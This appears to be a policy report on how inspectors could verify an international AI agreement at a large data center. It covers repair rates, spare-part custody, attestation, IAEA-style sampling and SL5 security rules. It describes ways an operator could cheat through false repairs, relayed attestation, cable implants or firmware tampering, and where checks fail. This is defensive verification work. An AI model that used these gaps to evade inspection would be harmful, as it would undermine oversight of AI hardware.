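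The central estimate is about eight crashes a day among 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each, based on IBM's rate of 2% of servers crashing each month. This includes some crashes caused by memory modules but leaves out GPU faults that didn't crash the server. The low estimate is about three GPU replacements a day, assuming that 1% of GPUs are replaced each year. One of the 128 GPUs in *DumpsterCluster* needed replacing in a year, which is 0.8%, and the one replacement that Lablup describes in detail, among 504 GPUs in 55 days, is equivalent to 1.3% a year.

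Other parts inside the server probably account for more repairs than accelerators do. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 servers that kept failing. GPUs were the cause in 28.2% of cases, memory modules in 20.5%, PCIe connections in 15.4%, network cards in 7.7%, power supplies in 5.1%, and processors and optical parts in 2.6% each. The rest were firmware problems or failures in a general diagnostic test. The estimate therefore assumes nearly two faults in other parts for every GPU fault. This ratio could be far off because it comes from a small group of unusually bad servers. In *DumpsterCluster* the ratio was seven to one, but from only eight replacements.

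For cables and optics, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites Alibaba figures showing that 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month. At one link per accelerator, that is about two failures a day. Large networks also have links between switches, so the central and high estimates assume two and three links per accelerator, all failing at the same rate. Switch failures add little to the total, since only about 0.05% of the switches nearest the servers crash or have critical errors each month.

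None of these records gives a rate for drives, fans, pumps and other cooling parts, or for power supplies that fail without stopping the server. The estimate uses assumed rates of 10%, 20% or 40% of servers needing such a repair each year. The last assumption is the number of openings per fault, to allow for Google's practice of reseating a part before replacing it.

| Repairs per day | Low | Central | High |
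|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and their boards | 3 | 8 | 17 |
| Memory, PCIe connections, network cards and similar parts | 5 | 16 | 32 |
| Drives, cooling parts and redundant power supplies | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Cables and optics | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total faults needing hands | 13 | 35 | 69 |
| Openings per fault | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Service events per day** | **about 13** | **about 50** | **about 140** |

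In the throughput formula, *r* is about 0.4, 1.5 or 4 service events per server per year. The high estimate combines every pessimistic assumption, so it is unlikely for a settled site. Even so, the 69 faults behind it are fewer than the 81 daily job failures implied by Meta's larger cluster. A verifier that doesn't monitor the network can leave cables and optics out of the count.

A new site could exceed even the high estimate for a while. Most of Delta's serious memory errors occurred while staff were still testing the machine. If the BlueLM percentages refer to servers, the early rate of 2% a day would mean 250 failures a day at a site of this size. The verifier's observers would have the most work at the start, unless the verifier sealed the servers only after early testing.

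Repairs would also cluster on a few machines. In Lablup's cluster, one server failed three times in 40 days, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases where a server was left out of a large job. The BlueLM engineers found that servers that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and kept them out of large training runs. A verifier could ask the operator to retire such servers, which would reduce the number of openings and remove an easy excuse for opening the same enclosure repeatedly.

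If each of the eight daily accelerator repairs in the central estimate replaced a whole board of eight GPUs, about 64 serial numbers would change every day, or more than 23,000 a year. That is nearly a quarter of the site's inventory.

One false board replacement a day would add about 12% to the central estimate of eight a day. Meta's failure rate changed sevenfold within a year for ordinary reasons, so a verifier who watched only the total would be unlikely to notice the addition and would have to check the boards.

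## Checking a replaced part before the seal goes back: technical tests and sampling

An observer who watches a technician fit a new board can confirm that it is the one the technician carried in, but not what happened to it at the factory, in transit or in the operator's stockroom. The verifier therefore has to start checking well before the repair, when the slowest tests can also be run without keeping a server idle.

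### From the sealed store to the rack

In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that attackers, including states, target servers, accelerators and networking gear to install backdoors. They say demand for AI hardware has created a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain". They focus on attacks against the operator, but a verifier must also treat the operator as a possible attacker.

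One arrangement would be a store on the site with two locks, like an Air Force vault, except that the operator would hold the key to one and the verifier the key to the other. Each spare would wait there until a repair needed it. A workable set of records, modelled on nuclear seal logs, might look like this:

| Handover | What to record | What a cheat could do without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer to carrier | Serial numbers and crate seal number, sent straight to the verifier | Slip in chips bought elsewhere |
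| Carrier to sealed store | Arrival time, state of the crate seal, number of parts | Alter parts on the way |
| Store to technician | Serial number, repair ticket, time, names of both keyholders | Draw a spare for a repair that never happens |
| Technician to server | Serial numbers in and out, position, photographs, new seal number | Fit a different part from the one issued |
| Server to quarantine | Old serial number, time, reported fault | Keep the old part |
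| Quarantine to manufacturer or shredder | Manufacturer's receipt, or both sides' signatures at the destruction | Sell or reuse a working part |

The times matter as much as the numbers. If a technician draws a spare at 9 a.m. and fits it at 4 p.m., someone may have had seven hours alone with it. The verifier could send such a spare back for a full check. Some spares will return to the store unused because reseating the old part worked, and these will need checking in again.

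With these records, the verifier can check that the number of parts that have arrived equals the number in the racks, the store and quarantine plus the number that have left. Nuclear accounts never balance exactly because the material has to be measured. In a worked example in an IAEA statistics manual (1982), errors in weighing and analysis alone give the material balance of a uranium fuel plant a standard deviation of about 212 kg. Accelerators can be counted exactly, so any difference means either a clerical mistake or an undeclared movement of parts. But the accounts can balance even if some of the parts in the racks have been altered.

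### What leaves the server

A removed part may hold the operator's secrets, such as the model weights on a drive. Guo and Tomlinson point out that if software doesn't clear a GPU's memory properly, the next customer on shared hardware may see some of the previous customer's data. A GPU's main memory soon loses its contents without power, but boards also have permanent storage for firmware and settings, and sometimes for passwords or keys. An operator will not want a foreign inspector to take such a board away.

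The verifier worries that a part declared broken still works. Testing every accelerator that the operator declares broken can't settle this alone, because honest operators also remove parts that pass a test. Some faults are intermittent, and Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips escape factory tests and can produce wrong results without any error message. Operators also remove healthy parts after misdiagnosing them, as sometimes happened at Google.

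Suppose that 20% of honestly removed accelerators pass a later test, and that the verifier tests 293 of the 6,100 removed in a year. About 59 would pass, give or take seven. If the operator had hidden 61 working accelerators among the 6,100, the expected number of passes would rise by two or three, too few to distinguish from chance.

Controlling where the removed part goes is more reliable than trying to determine whether it has failed. Even a working accelerator is of no use to a hidden data center once both sides have watched it go through a shredder. Destroying the part on site also protects the operator's secrets, although the operator loses the part's repair or warranty value. Returning it to the manufacturer preserves that value, but the manufacturer must then tell the verifier directly that it has arrived and, later, whether it was scrapped or repaired. Otherwise a refurbished board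 could turn up at another site under a serial number the verifier believes is out of use.

### Serial numbers and photographs

Comparing a part's serial number with the inventory is the quickest check and might take a minute. A match proves only that the number is on the list, since a cheater can move stickers between parts, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme. Reading the number electronically avoids relying on the sticker, but the number then passes through the operator's software, which could change it.

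Photographing the open machine and comparing the picture with a reference might take a few minutes. The technician has to wait for the photographs before sliding the GPU shuttle back in, because the chassis then hides most of it. A good match shows that nobody has added or removed anything visible, but it does not cover the space under a heat sink or the inside of a chip's package. The closest evidence on how well people make such comparisons comes from the laboratory experiments in which they missed about 30% of rare targets. Software might do better, but it would also flag harmless differences whenever a manufacturer revised a board.

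### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, the verifier doesn't have to rely on a label or on the operator's software. It works in five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, unchangeable code inside it checks the signature on its firmware and records a fingerprint of that firmware, called a measurement.
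3. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, so that the operator can't replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the random number and the measurements with its secret key and returns them.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, finds the chip in its inventory and compares the measurements with a list of approved firmware.

Because the key never leaves the chip, the verifier doesn't have to trust the server around it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires this for accelerators that handle the most sensitive models. The exchange is quick, but the technician has to reassemble and power up the server first.

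A correct attestation response shows that a chip with a registered key answered and that it started with approved firmware. The chip may not be in this rack, though, because an operator could relay the challenge to a chip elsewhere. To confirm its location, the verifier would need to control the connection or also inspect the machine.

The attestation response also doesn't cover the board, the cables or anything else outside the chip. The chip measures the code it loads, so clipping a recording device to a cable changes neither the accelerator's firmware nor its measurements. An extra, unregistered accelerator can't fail attestation, because the verifier never sends it a request.

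Guo and Tomlinson name other server parts that run their own firmware, such as network cards, storage controllers and the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely. This firmware runs beneath the operating system and can survive reinstalling the system or replacing the disk. The management controller can also change how the server starts and install other firmware. Each of these parts would need its own attestation. If a motherboard repair replaces the Trusted Platform Module, the verifier has to register the new module before it can trust the module's signatures.

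Some accelerators also depend on the server's main processor. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, NVIDIA's Blackwell generation relies on a protected area of that processor to isolate the accelerator's memory and verify its code. Replacing the processor therefore affects how far the accelerator's security guarantee can be trusted. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC removes this dependence on the processor.

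Vendors' threat models, which describe the attacks their products should withstand, often exclude physical attacks. Research published in 2025 and 2026 has shown that someone with physical access to a machine, such as a repair technician, can weaken the protections on which attestation depends. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* expects that inspectors would still have to confirm that any verification features built into chips are present and intact. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the right goal against states is evidence of tampering, as in IAEA verification, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

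The security features need testing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that attestation gives valid proofs, that the chip rejects unsigned firmware, and that the server can't read the chip's protected memory. At a monitored site, the verifier could run these tests on spares before they go into storage.

### Functional tests, X-rays and destruction

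A stress test like NVIDIA's, or Google's longer ones, is designed to find faults and can miss tampering. A verifier could learn slightly more by attaching its own power meter during the test. An unlisted accelerator running at full load would raise the reading, but a small added device, or an accelerator left idle until the inspector left, might not.

Published results on power measurement concern what a cluster is doing, not whether its parts have been altered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that used signals such as power and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The tests took place on cooperative systems, and nobody has systematically tried to fool such software. The same paper found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. To use power readings to find altered parts, a verifier would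 have to run its own trials on deliberately altered parts.

X-ray inspection can reveal a component under a heat sink or inside a package, or a difference between two boards that look alike, but ordinary equipment can't resolve the individual circuits inside a modern chip. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists it, with visual inspection and simulation, among the assessment methods it takes from NIST, which gives no times or error rates for them. The technician would have to take the board to a machine, so this check belongs in the store. At an assumed half hour per board, one machine could examine 17 spares in a working day of eight and a half hours, which is roughly what the site would use each day if accelerators failed at the highest rate estimated.

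To see those circuits, a laboratory has to remove the packaging and photograph the chip layer by layer, which destroys it. The photographs are direct evidence about that chip but only statistical evidence about the others. The laboratory also needs something to compare them with, and the chip's designer may refuse to share the design. Even if the designer shares it, Baker and colleagues list checking whether a scanned layout matches the design as an unsolved research problem, along with making tamper-proof server enclosures.

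If a new accelerator costs $30,000, destroying 290 a year would cost about $8.7 million. Failed accelerators are much cheaper to destroy because the operator would lose them anyway. Examining them can also reveal tampering after installation, but only once the part has failed.

### How many parts to check

A verifier can't check every replaced part, just as safeguards inspectors can't measure every container in a large store. The inspectors use a formula to decide how many to check. Suppose technicians fit *N* parts in a year, *d* of them are bad, and the verifier picks *n* of the *N* at random to check. If the check is perfect, the verifier misses the problem only when all *d* bad parts are among the *N* − *n* it did not pick.

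The chance that the first bad part is among those is (*N* − *n*)/*N*, or 1 − *n*/*N*. For the second it is (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which is slightly smaller, and so on. When *d* is small compared with *N*, these factors are nearly equal, so the chance of missing all the bad parts is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If the verifier is willing to accept a chance β of missing them all, it can set this expression equal to β and solve for *n*:

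*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

The IAEA manual gives an example with 12,000 items, each containing 20 kg of uranium. The inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting that 1,500 kg is missing, so β, the chance of failing to detect it, is 5%. An operator would have to empty at least 75 items to remove that much, and the formula gives 470 checks. This is slightly more than necessary because the formula treats all the factors as equal to the largest. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case relevant to safeguards.

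For an AI site, *N* could be about 6,100 accelerator swaps a year, the high estimate from the Llama 3 training run. The table shows how many checks are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad part. The last column assumes that a check detects a bad part only 70% of the time.

| Bad parts among 6,100 | Checks needed, perfect check | Checks needed, 70% check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,795 | Impossible (70% chance at most) |
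| 2 | 4,736 | Impossible (91% at most) |
| 3 | 3,853 | 5,504 |
| 10 | 1,580 | 2,256 |
| 61 | 293 | 418 |
| 365 | 50 | 72 |

If 61 parts are bad, or 1% of the total, checking about 290 is enough, less than one a day. If only one part is bad, the verifier has to check about 5,800, or 16 a day. An operator who diverted one board every day through false repairs would be in the last row, and 50 well-chosen checks a year would probably expose the diversion.

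The target is better set as a number of altered parts than as a percentage, because the harm depends on the number. At a site with 2,920 swaps a year (the central estimate of eight a day), a 1% target is only 29 parts, and detecting that many takes 287 checks. A verifier whose target was 61 altered parts at that site would need just 140. With a percentage target, the number of altered parts that could go undetected would also rise with the number of swaps.

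The operator must not know in advance which swaps the verifier will check, as with inspections under the mailbox scheme. The verifier could draw a random number when the technician finishes, giving each swap about a one-in-21 chance of inspection in the 61-part case.

The calculation also gives the chance of finding a bad part by the end of the year. If the verifier wants to find at least one of five bad parts within the month they are installed, it must check 230 of the roughly 508 swaps made each month. Over a year, that is more than nine times as many checks as the annual plan for finding at least one of 61 bad parts.

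Under the IAEA plan, a single defect counts as detection, which keeps the sample small but means that an innocent mistake can count too. If an honest operator's technicians mistyped 61 serial numbers in a year, the 293 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A verifier should expect such mistakes, since Google's technicians make similar ones. Under the manual, inspectors decide how to respond. Its suggestions include working out how much the error affects the accounts, or letting the facility correct its records before another inspection. Inspectors at a server hall would need a similar second step, such as checking the part itself before making any accusation.

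### Several kinds of part

The formula treats all items as equally valuable to a cheat. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, noted that this is usually untrue to some extent even for nuclear material, whose containers vary in weight. A memory module and a board with eight accelerators differ far more in value. The usual remedy is to sort items into groups, called strata, and calculate a sample size for each.

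A cheat who stays below the limit in every group is still likely to be caught, as an example in the IAEA manual shows. In the example, the operator spreads the theft of 1,500 kg over seven strata in three different ways. The chance of missing the theft in any one stratum is often high, but the chance of missing it in all seven is between 4.3% and 4.9%. This works because each stratum's sample is large enough to catch the whole theft if it all took place there. An AI verifier could do the same for accelerators, network cards and storage controllers, once it had decided how many altered parts of each type would amount to a violation.

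An inspector has to check a board that carries eight accelerators either as eight separate items or as one item with a thorough check of the whole board. If someone has altered one accelerator and the inspector tests one at random, the chance of picking the altered one is one in eight, however good the test is.

### When a check can miss a bad part

Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation*, separate the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance, *q*, that the measurement identifies it. Each bad part then escapes detection with probability 1 − *qn*/*N*, so the required sample is the earlier figure divided by *q*. For 61 bad parts and a check that identifies a bad part 70% of the time, the verifier needs 418 checks instead of 293, a modest increase.

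When only one or two parts are bad, no sample is large enough to make up for an unreliable test. If a test catches a bad part 70% of the time, the chance of finding a single bad part is only 70% even if every part is tested. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann make the same point about nuclear instruments in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*. A larger sample can reach the detection goal only if the instrument would exceed that goal when the sample contained all the defects. Otherwise the inspector needs a better instrument.

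Dividing by *q* also assumes that misses are independent, but technical checks often miss the same kind of alteration every time. A photograph will miss every implant under a heat sink, and accelerator attestation will miss every device attached to a cable. For those alterations *q* is zero, so taking 5,000 photographs is no better than taking 50. Adding a different kind of check helps more here than repeating the same one.

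Nuclear inspectors measure many items crudely and a few precisely. A few precise measurements are enough because an operator who takes only a little from each item has to tamper with many of them. In the IAEA's uranium example, the crude instrument detects a loss of more than 20% from an item. An operator who takes slightly less than that from each item would pass all 470 crude checks, but would have to tamper with 375 items to collect 1,500 kg. Inspectors then need to measure only 96 items with a precise instrument to find one of them.

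The same approach works against an operator that is stealing accelerators or adding them in large numbers, but it fails against a subtle alteration to a single important part. One altered management controller might be enough to interfere with a server that produces the verifier's own records, so the operator would not need to alter 375 of them. The tampering that is hardest to detect would then also affect the fewest parts, and the verifier would have to apply its most demanding check to almost every part.

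Spare parts for the verifier's sensors, and for the few controllers its evidence depends on, would be cheaper to leave out of the sampling plan. The verifier could buy these spares itself, keep them under its own seal, and watch each one go in, which would replace most of the testing. For ordinary accelerators, where a violation might take hundreds of false swaps, the verifier could check serial numbers and attestation on every repair and reserve slower tests for a few hundred randomly chosen parts.

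The IAEA can calculate *d* by dividing a significant quantity, the amount of material that would matter, by the amount in each item. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* explains that the result determines the sample size. An AI agreement would have to specify the equivalent number for each type of part before anyone could say whether a site needs 50 checks a year or 5,800.

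## Rules proposed for AI data centers and what they say about servicing

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* contains an entry rule for AI data centers much like the Air Force's. The rule, control PE-2(3), applies in Red Zones, the hardened areas that house every system with network access to protected AI models. Only people with the highest clearance may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff with the second-highest clearance, needs continuous escort by someone with the highest, and the operator must log everything the escorted people do.

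SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. It means security that could plausibly defeat the most capable state attackers, whose operations might have the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach that level within six months of choosing to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, participants include decision-makers from AI labs, data center operators and chip providers.

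A company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its Red Zones. The task force lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification gives a verifier no assurance if the operator is cheating.

### Clearance levels and the people who do repairs

The task force assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, according to the job's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's clearance questionnaire. The obligations increase with the level:

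- SenL-1 and SenL-2 staff sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring, which consists of periodic criminal checks and account audits.
- SenL-3 staff must also report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs.
- SenL-4 staff must also give notice of travel, and interviewers speak to them and their references.
- SenL-5 staff, the custodians of model weights, follow special protocols, work under intensive monitoring and accept restrictions after they leave.

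The employer rescreens SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13 months.

These levels reflect how far the company trusts someone with its models, not whether they understand server hardware. A SenL-5 researcher could escort a manufacturer's engineer through a GPU board replacement without knowing what the board should look like. The Air Force requires its escorts to be able to detect an incorrect act, but PE-2(3) does not. It also doesn't set a distance or require a line of sight. If a whole server hall is one Red Zone, two people at opposite ends would arguably comply.

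An operator could clear its own hardware technicians to SenL-5 for repairs, but this would put people who replace fans in the same group as those who handle model weights. Custodians would have to spend their days escorting any technicians left at a lower level. A separate SenL-5 role for hall staff, with no right to handle weights, would avoid both problems.

The manufacturer usually replaces failed GPU boards, so escorted visits by outside engineers would be routine. If two authorised people had to be present with the engineer, each visit would occupy at least three people, as under the Air Force's rules. Staffing these visits would be hardest at a new site, where hardware tends to fail most often and many technicians may still be waiting for clearance. The task force allows provisional access during vetting if the operator adds compensating controls.

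The SL5 Task Force doubts that private vetting is good enough against state attackers. A web edition of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* updated on 4 June 2026 has 43 controls in ten families, the same as in March. The task force's *Personnel Screening*, a page from what appears to be a working copy of that edition, offers two ways to vet people with unescorted access to the areas that hold model weights. Companies can apply the SenL system themselves or partner with a government that uses its own investigators. The government route gives the strongest assurance but may depend on new legal authority.

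Government vetting of technicians would help the operator more than it would help a foreign verifier. A technician vetted by the operator's government is less likely to steal model weights for a rival state, but may be more willing to carry out a false repair if that government orders one.

### What the standard leaves to older rules

None of the ten control families in version 0.1 covers maintenance. The task force began with requirements that companies must plan for years ahead, such as buildings and chip features, and repair procedures can wait longer. It wrote its controls as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's baseline for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret.

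The NIST catalogue has a separate family of maintenance controls. FedRAMP, the program through which the US government approves cloud services for its own use, reproduces the family's 28 controls and enhancements in *Maintenance (MA)*. The table lists the main requirements in the order they arise in a repair, and its last column suggests what a verifier would have to add.

| Stage of the repair | What the operator must do under the NIST rules | What a verifier would need as well |
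|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Keep a list of authorised maintenance staff or companies | The list, before the visit |
| Tools | Approve the tools, inspect them for unauthorised changes and check diagnostic media for malicious code | Its own check of the tools |
| Work | Have a cleared and technically qualified employee escort anyone without authorisation | An observer who answers to the verifier |
| Removal of a part | Have a designated person approve it, and first wipe specified information from its storage | A say in the approval, and control of where the part goes |
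| Return to service | Check that every security control the repair might have affected still works | Its own re-verification |
| Record | Document the repair, with contents that the operator chooses | Serial numbers, seal numbers and times |

Requiring escorts to be technically qualified fills the gap in PE-2(3). According to older guidance reproduced on STIG Viewer, the maintenance rules cover people who work on the computers, while PE-2 covers people whose jobs only take them near the computers, such as cleaners and building engineers. Under the SL5 version of PE-2(3), cleaners and cooling engineers without SenL-5 clearance would also need continuous escorts in a Red Zone. The earlier estimate of about 50 service events a day leaves out most of these visits.

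Much of NIST's maintenance control family leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as who approves the removal of a part or what a repair record must contain. FedRAMP leaves both of these blank. An AI agreement could fill them in, for example by requiring the verifier's signature before a part leaves the site. Operators that already follow the NIST rules would then have less to change.

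One of the stricter enhancements requires automated records of every repair "requested, scheduled, in process, and completed". FedRAMP includes it only in Class D, the class with the most maintenance controls. Such records would let a verifier see repairs that the operator requested and then cancelled, which would not appear in a log of completed work. The operator would still keep these records, so the verifier would want a copy of each request as soon as the operator made it.

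#### Wiping the machine before an engineer arrives

NIST also requires the operator to wipe the system's volatile memory before maintenance staff without the necessary clearance start work, then remove or disconnect any storage that keeps its contents without power. If the operator can't do this, it must use alternative safeguards. FedRAMP requires the escort in Classes C and D, but the wiping only in Class D.

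The condition protects the operator's secrets from the engineer, but it causes two problems for a verifier. Wiping the memory could destroy evidence of what the server had been computing. Removing the drives means opening more of the machine and handling more parts than the fault requires, which would give a dishonest technician more opportunities to tamper. The verifier could ask the operator to copy agreed activity logs to a sealed recorder before the wipe, and keep the drives in view until the technician refits them.

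The SL5 Task Force will also have to decide whether uncleared engineers may do maintenance under escort. According to myctrl.tools, a third-party guide to these controls, Impact Level 6 includes both the escort rule and a rule that people who maintain classified systems hold clearances themselves. If the task force applied the clearance rule to AI systems unchanged, an escorted engineer without clearance could no longer replace a GPU board. PE-2(3), by contrast, provides for escorted vendors.

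#### Diagnostic tools and remote repairs

An escort can't see what a technician's laptop is doing, but the NIST rules also require operators to monitor maintenance tools, and the Impact Level 6 baseline adds monitoring of tools that run with special privileges. The SL5 rules are stricter in Weight Enclaves, the isolated parts of a Red Zone whose computers can read the model weights directly. Only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run there. A manufacturer's diagnostic program would need approval before the engineer arrived, so a fault that required a program not yet approved could keep the server out of service longer. But a verifier could check the approved programs in advance and treat any other as a violation.

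Manufacturers often diagnose faults over a network connection. NIST allows this if the operator approves and records each session, uses strong authentication and closes the connection afterwards. The SL5 Task Force prohibits all outside connections to the protected network. Engineers who would otherwise log in remotely may therefore have to travel to the site, which would increase the number of escorted visits.

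#### A workshop for opened servers

NIST's maintenance control MA-7 lets an organisation restrict repairs of chosen equipment to trusted maintenance facilities. None of FedRAMP's baselines include it, but it would suit a monitored data center. A technician could pull the whole failed server out of its rack with its seal intact and slide in a spare that the verifier had already checked and sealed. Technicians would then repair the failed server in an on-site workshop under fixed cameras.

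This would move most server openings from thousands of possible places to a few benches, where one observer could watch them in turn and keep reference photographs at hand. The verifier could also examine a repaired server for longer, because the spare would already be running in its place. The operator would need more spare servers, and someone would still have to watch the swap in the hall. The arrangement would be harder for rack-sized systems such as NVIDIA's GB200.

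#### The NIST draft of July 2026

NIST has also begun writing security guidance for AI data centers. The July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, open for public comment until 25 September, describes hardware failures as happening "daily, sometimes hourly" and warns that trusted employees and contractors could steal or sabotage models. But it covers only the computing environment, leaving the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and personnel to a separate initiative, and it contains no rules for repair visits. Guo and Tomlinson say there are currently no established standards specifically for AI data center security.

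Their advice on fault tolerance does affect servicing. They recommend software that recomputes only the work lost when a server fails, while the others continue the training run. Storage systems can likewise hide a failed disk from the programs that use it. The better this software works, the longer a broken server can wait for a technician and an observer. They also recommend building continuous monitoring and compliance checks into data centers from the start, so that users and exporters can see the results. Users and exporters would have to trust the operator's equipment.

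### Fitting a verifier into a protected hall

The SL5 rules assume an honest operator, and some of the equipment that proposals for verifying AI agreements call for would break them.

The proposals conflict most clearly over cameras. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, international inspectors would install their own cameras and aim them at the chips. The SL5 Task Force bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from Red Zones, and requires wired connections for all equipment. It makes no exception for fixed surveillance cameras, although the ban could be read as not covering them, because the underlying NIST control concerns devices for collaboration, such as video conferencing. The remotely directed video walkthroughs proposed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would also need an outside connection.

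A workable compromise might be a wired camera whose recorder stays in the hall under the verifier's seal, much as the IAEA leaves some photographs at nuclear sites. Inspectors would watch the recordings there and take away only their conclusions. The operator could be sure that the recordings stayed on site, but the verifier would learn of a problem only at its next visit.

Under the ban on outside connections, neither electronic seals nor remote attestation could report directly to a verifier elsewhere. The task force does call for continuous attestation checks on accelerators that handle protected models, with a tamper-evident log. An inspector could compare gaps in that log with the seal log and the repair tickets. A gap without a ticket would need an explanation, although an accidental crash would also leave such a gap.

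An inspector from another government would have no SenL-5 clearance, so the operator would have to treat them like a visiting engineer. If an outside engineer replaced a board, at least four people would be involved: the engineer, the inspector and two cleared employees. PE-2(3) sets no limit on how many visitors one person may escort, so an agreement would have to settle the number. The operator would also have a log of everything the inspector did, and could learn from it what inspectors look at and which repairs they skip.

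#### Shielded racks and sealed enclosures

Weight Enclaves requires shielded racks that weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Unlike an ordinary open rack, a shielded rack is a metal cabinet with a door that a verifier can seal. But the cabinet also hides the servers from a camera in the aisle, and opening the door for one failed server exposes all the others. Sealing each server separately would limit what the verifier had to check after each repair.

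The shielding was not designed to resist tampering by the rack's owner. Tamper-proof enclosures are still an unsolved problem, as Baker and colleagues noted, so the verifier would depend on someone examining the enclosure after every repair.

The SL5 approach to inspecting hardware would help here because it continues after delivery. The task force wants operators to inspect critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. The underlying NIST control also allows random inspections and inspections prompted by warning signs, such as a change in packaging or factory location. A verifier could use the same schedule but choose the components itself.

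The SL5 rules would complicate the search for diverted parts. Each Weight Enclave has a physical limit on how much data it can send out, so that attackers can't extract the weights over the network. Larger transfers between sites must use encrypted drives. Honest staff would therefore carry drives out through the portals that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes, and guards could not read the drives' contents. The verifier would need to record each drive's serial number and confirm its arrival, just as it would for a failed part.

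### How long an inspection stays valid

Inspectors can already check a data center with existing technology by counting chips, reading serial numbers, installing cameras and applying seals, as nuclear inspectors have done for decades with other equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes physical inspection as deployable today. Features built into chips take far longer because manufacturers must design them in before production, which the SL5 Task Force says takes years. A government that wanted verification next year would have to start with inspectors. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient also starts with them.

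The same paper on hardware-level governance calls physical inspection labour-intensive and incapable of continuous monitoring. An inspector sees the hall only during a visit, while a device in each server can report all the time. Doubling the number of chips also roughly doubles the work of inspecting them all.

These positions conflict only if technicians often open servers between visits. If the servers mostly stay shut, seals can keep the results of one full inspection valid for months, and later visits consist largely of checking seals. Those results stop being valid for any server that a technician opens.

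Estimates from earlier failure records were about 0.4, 1.5 or 4 service events per server per year. If these events fall on servers at random, the share of servers opened at least once within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the yearly rate.

| Time since the full inspection | Low rate (0.4) | Central rate (1.5) | High rate (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3% | 12% | 28% |
| Six months | 18% | 53% | 86% |
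| One year | 33% | 78% | 98% |

At the central rate, technicians would open about 1,450 of a hall's 12,500 servers in the month between two inspections. The table probably overstates how many servers are opened, because faults cluster on a few bad servers, the same fault can lead to several openings, and the rates include some cable repairs. But even half as many would be too many to re-verify fully on a short visit.

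Openings between visits do less harm under an agreement that only limits the number of accelerators than under one that restricts what they compute, because altering a single sensor or piece of firmware could defeat a restriction on computation.

The draft treaty on artificial superintelligence would require some chips to stay switched off. These are the easiest case, because nobody needs to repair an idle server until its owner wants to use it again. A hall of these chips would be much more like a plutonium store than a working data center, and the verifier could seal it and treat any opening as suspicious.

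If the operator of a hall in use repaired servers in batches, the verifier could send observers for a few busy days instead of keeping a permanent team there. The verifier would still have to cover emergencies and any fault that the operator could not leave until the next batch.

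## Can the procedures keep pace: an estimate for a site of 100,000 accelerators

The verifier would need about 21 observers to have one attend every opening at a site of 100,000 accelerators. Fifty service events a day at 1.5 hours each take 27,375 hours a year. An observer who works 220 days a year and spends six hours of each shift beside a machine covers 1,320 hours.

Few of the inputs to this calculation, or to the later ones, are measurements.

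| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Service events a day | 50 (range 13 to 140) | Partly measured: real crash and interruption counts, with assumed rates for drives and cooling parts and an assumed number of openings per fault |
| Observer's time per event | 1.5 hours | Assumed |
| Observers per event | 1 | A choice for the verifier |
| Productive hours per shift | 6 | Assumed |
| Working days a year | 220 | Assumed |
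| Chance that a check misses an illicit change | 30% | Measured for people looking for rare targets in laboratories, assumed for seals, cameras and later checks |
| Accelerator failures a day, for the repair windows | 17 | High estimate, from measured interruptions and the assumption that each led to a repair |
| Accelerators that one failure stops | 8 or 72 | Hardware design, with the assumption that the whole unit stops |

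In 1.5 hours the observer has to walk to the rack, read the old seal, watch the work, photograph the interior, wait for a 20-minute stress test to finish and fit a new seal. That is ample time for a power supply but tight for a GPU board that needs a lift. For the GB200, NVIDIA gives customers replacement instructions only for power supplies, power-shelf controllers and cache drives, and refers them to its support desk for anything else, so an observer may also have to wait for advice or an engineer. The table shows how many observers the site needs at different event counts and durations.

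| Service events a day | 1 hour each | 1.5 hours each | 3 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
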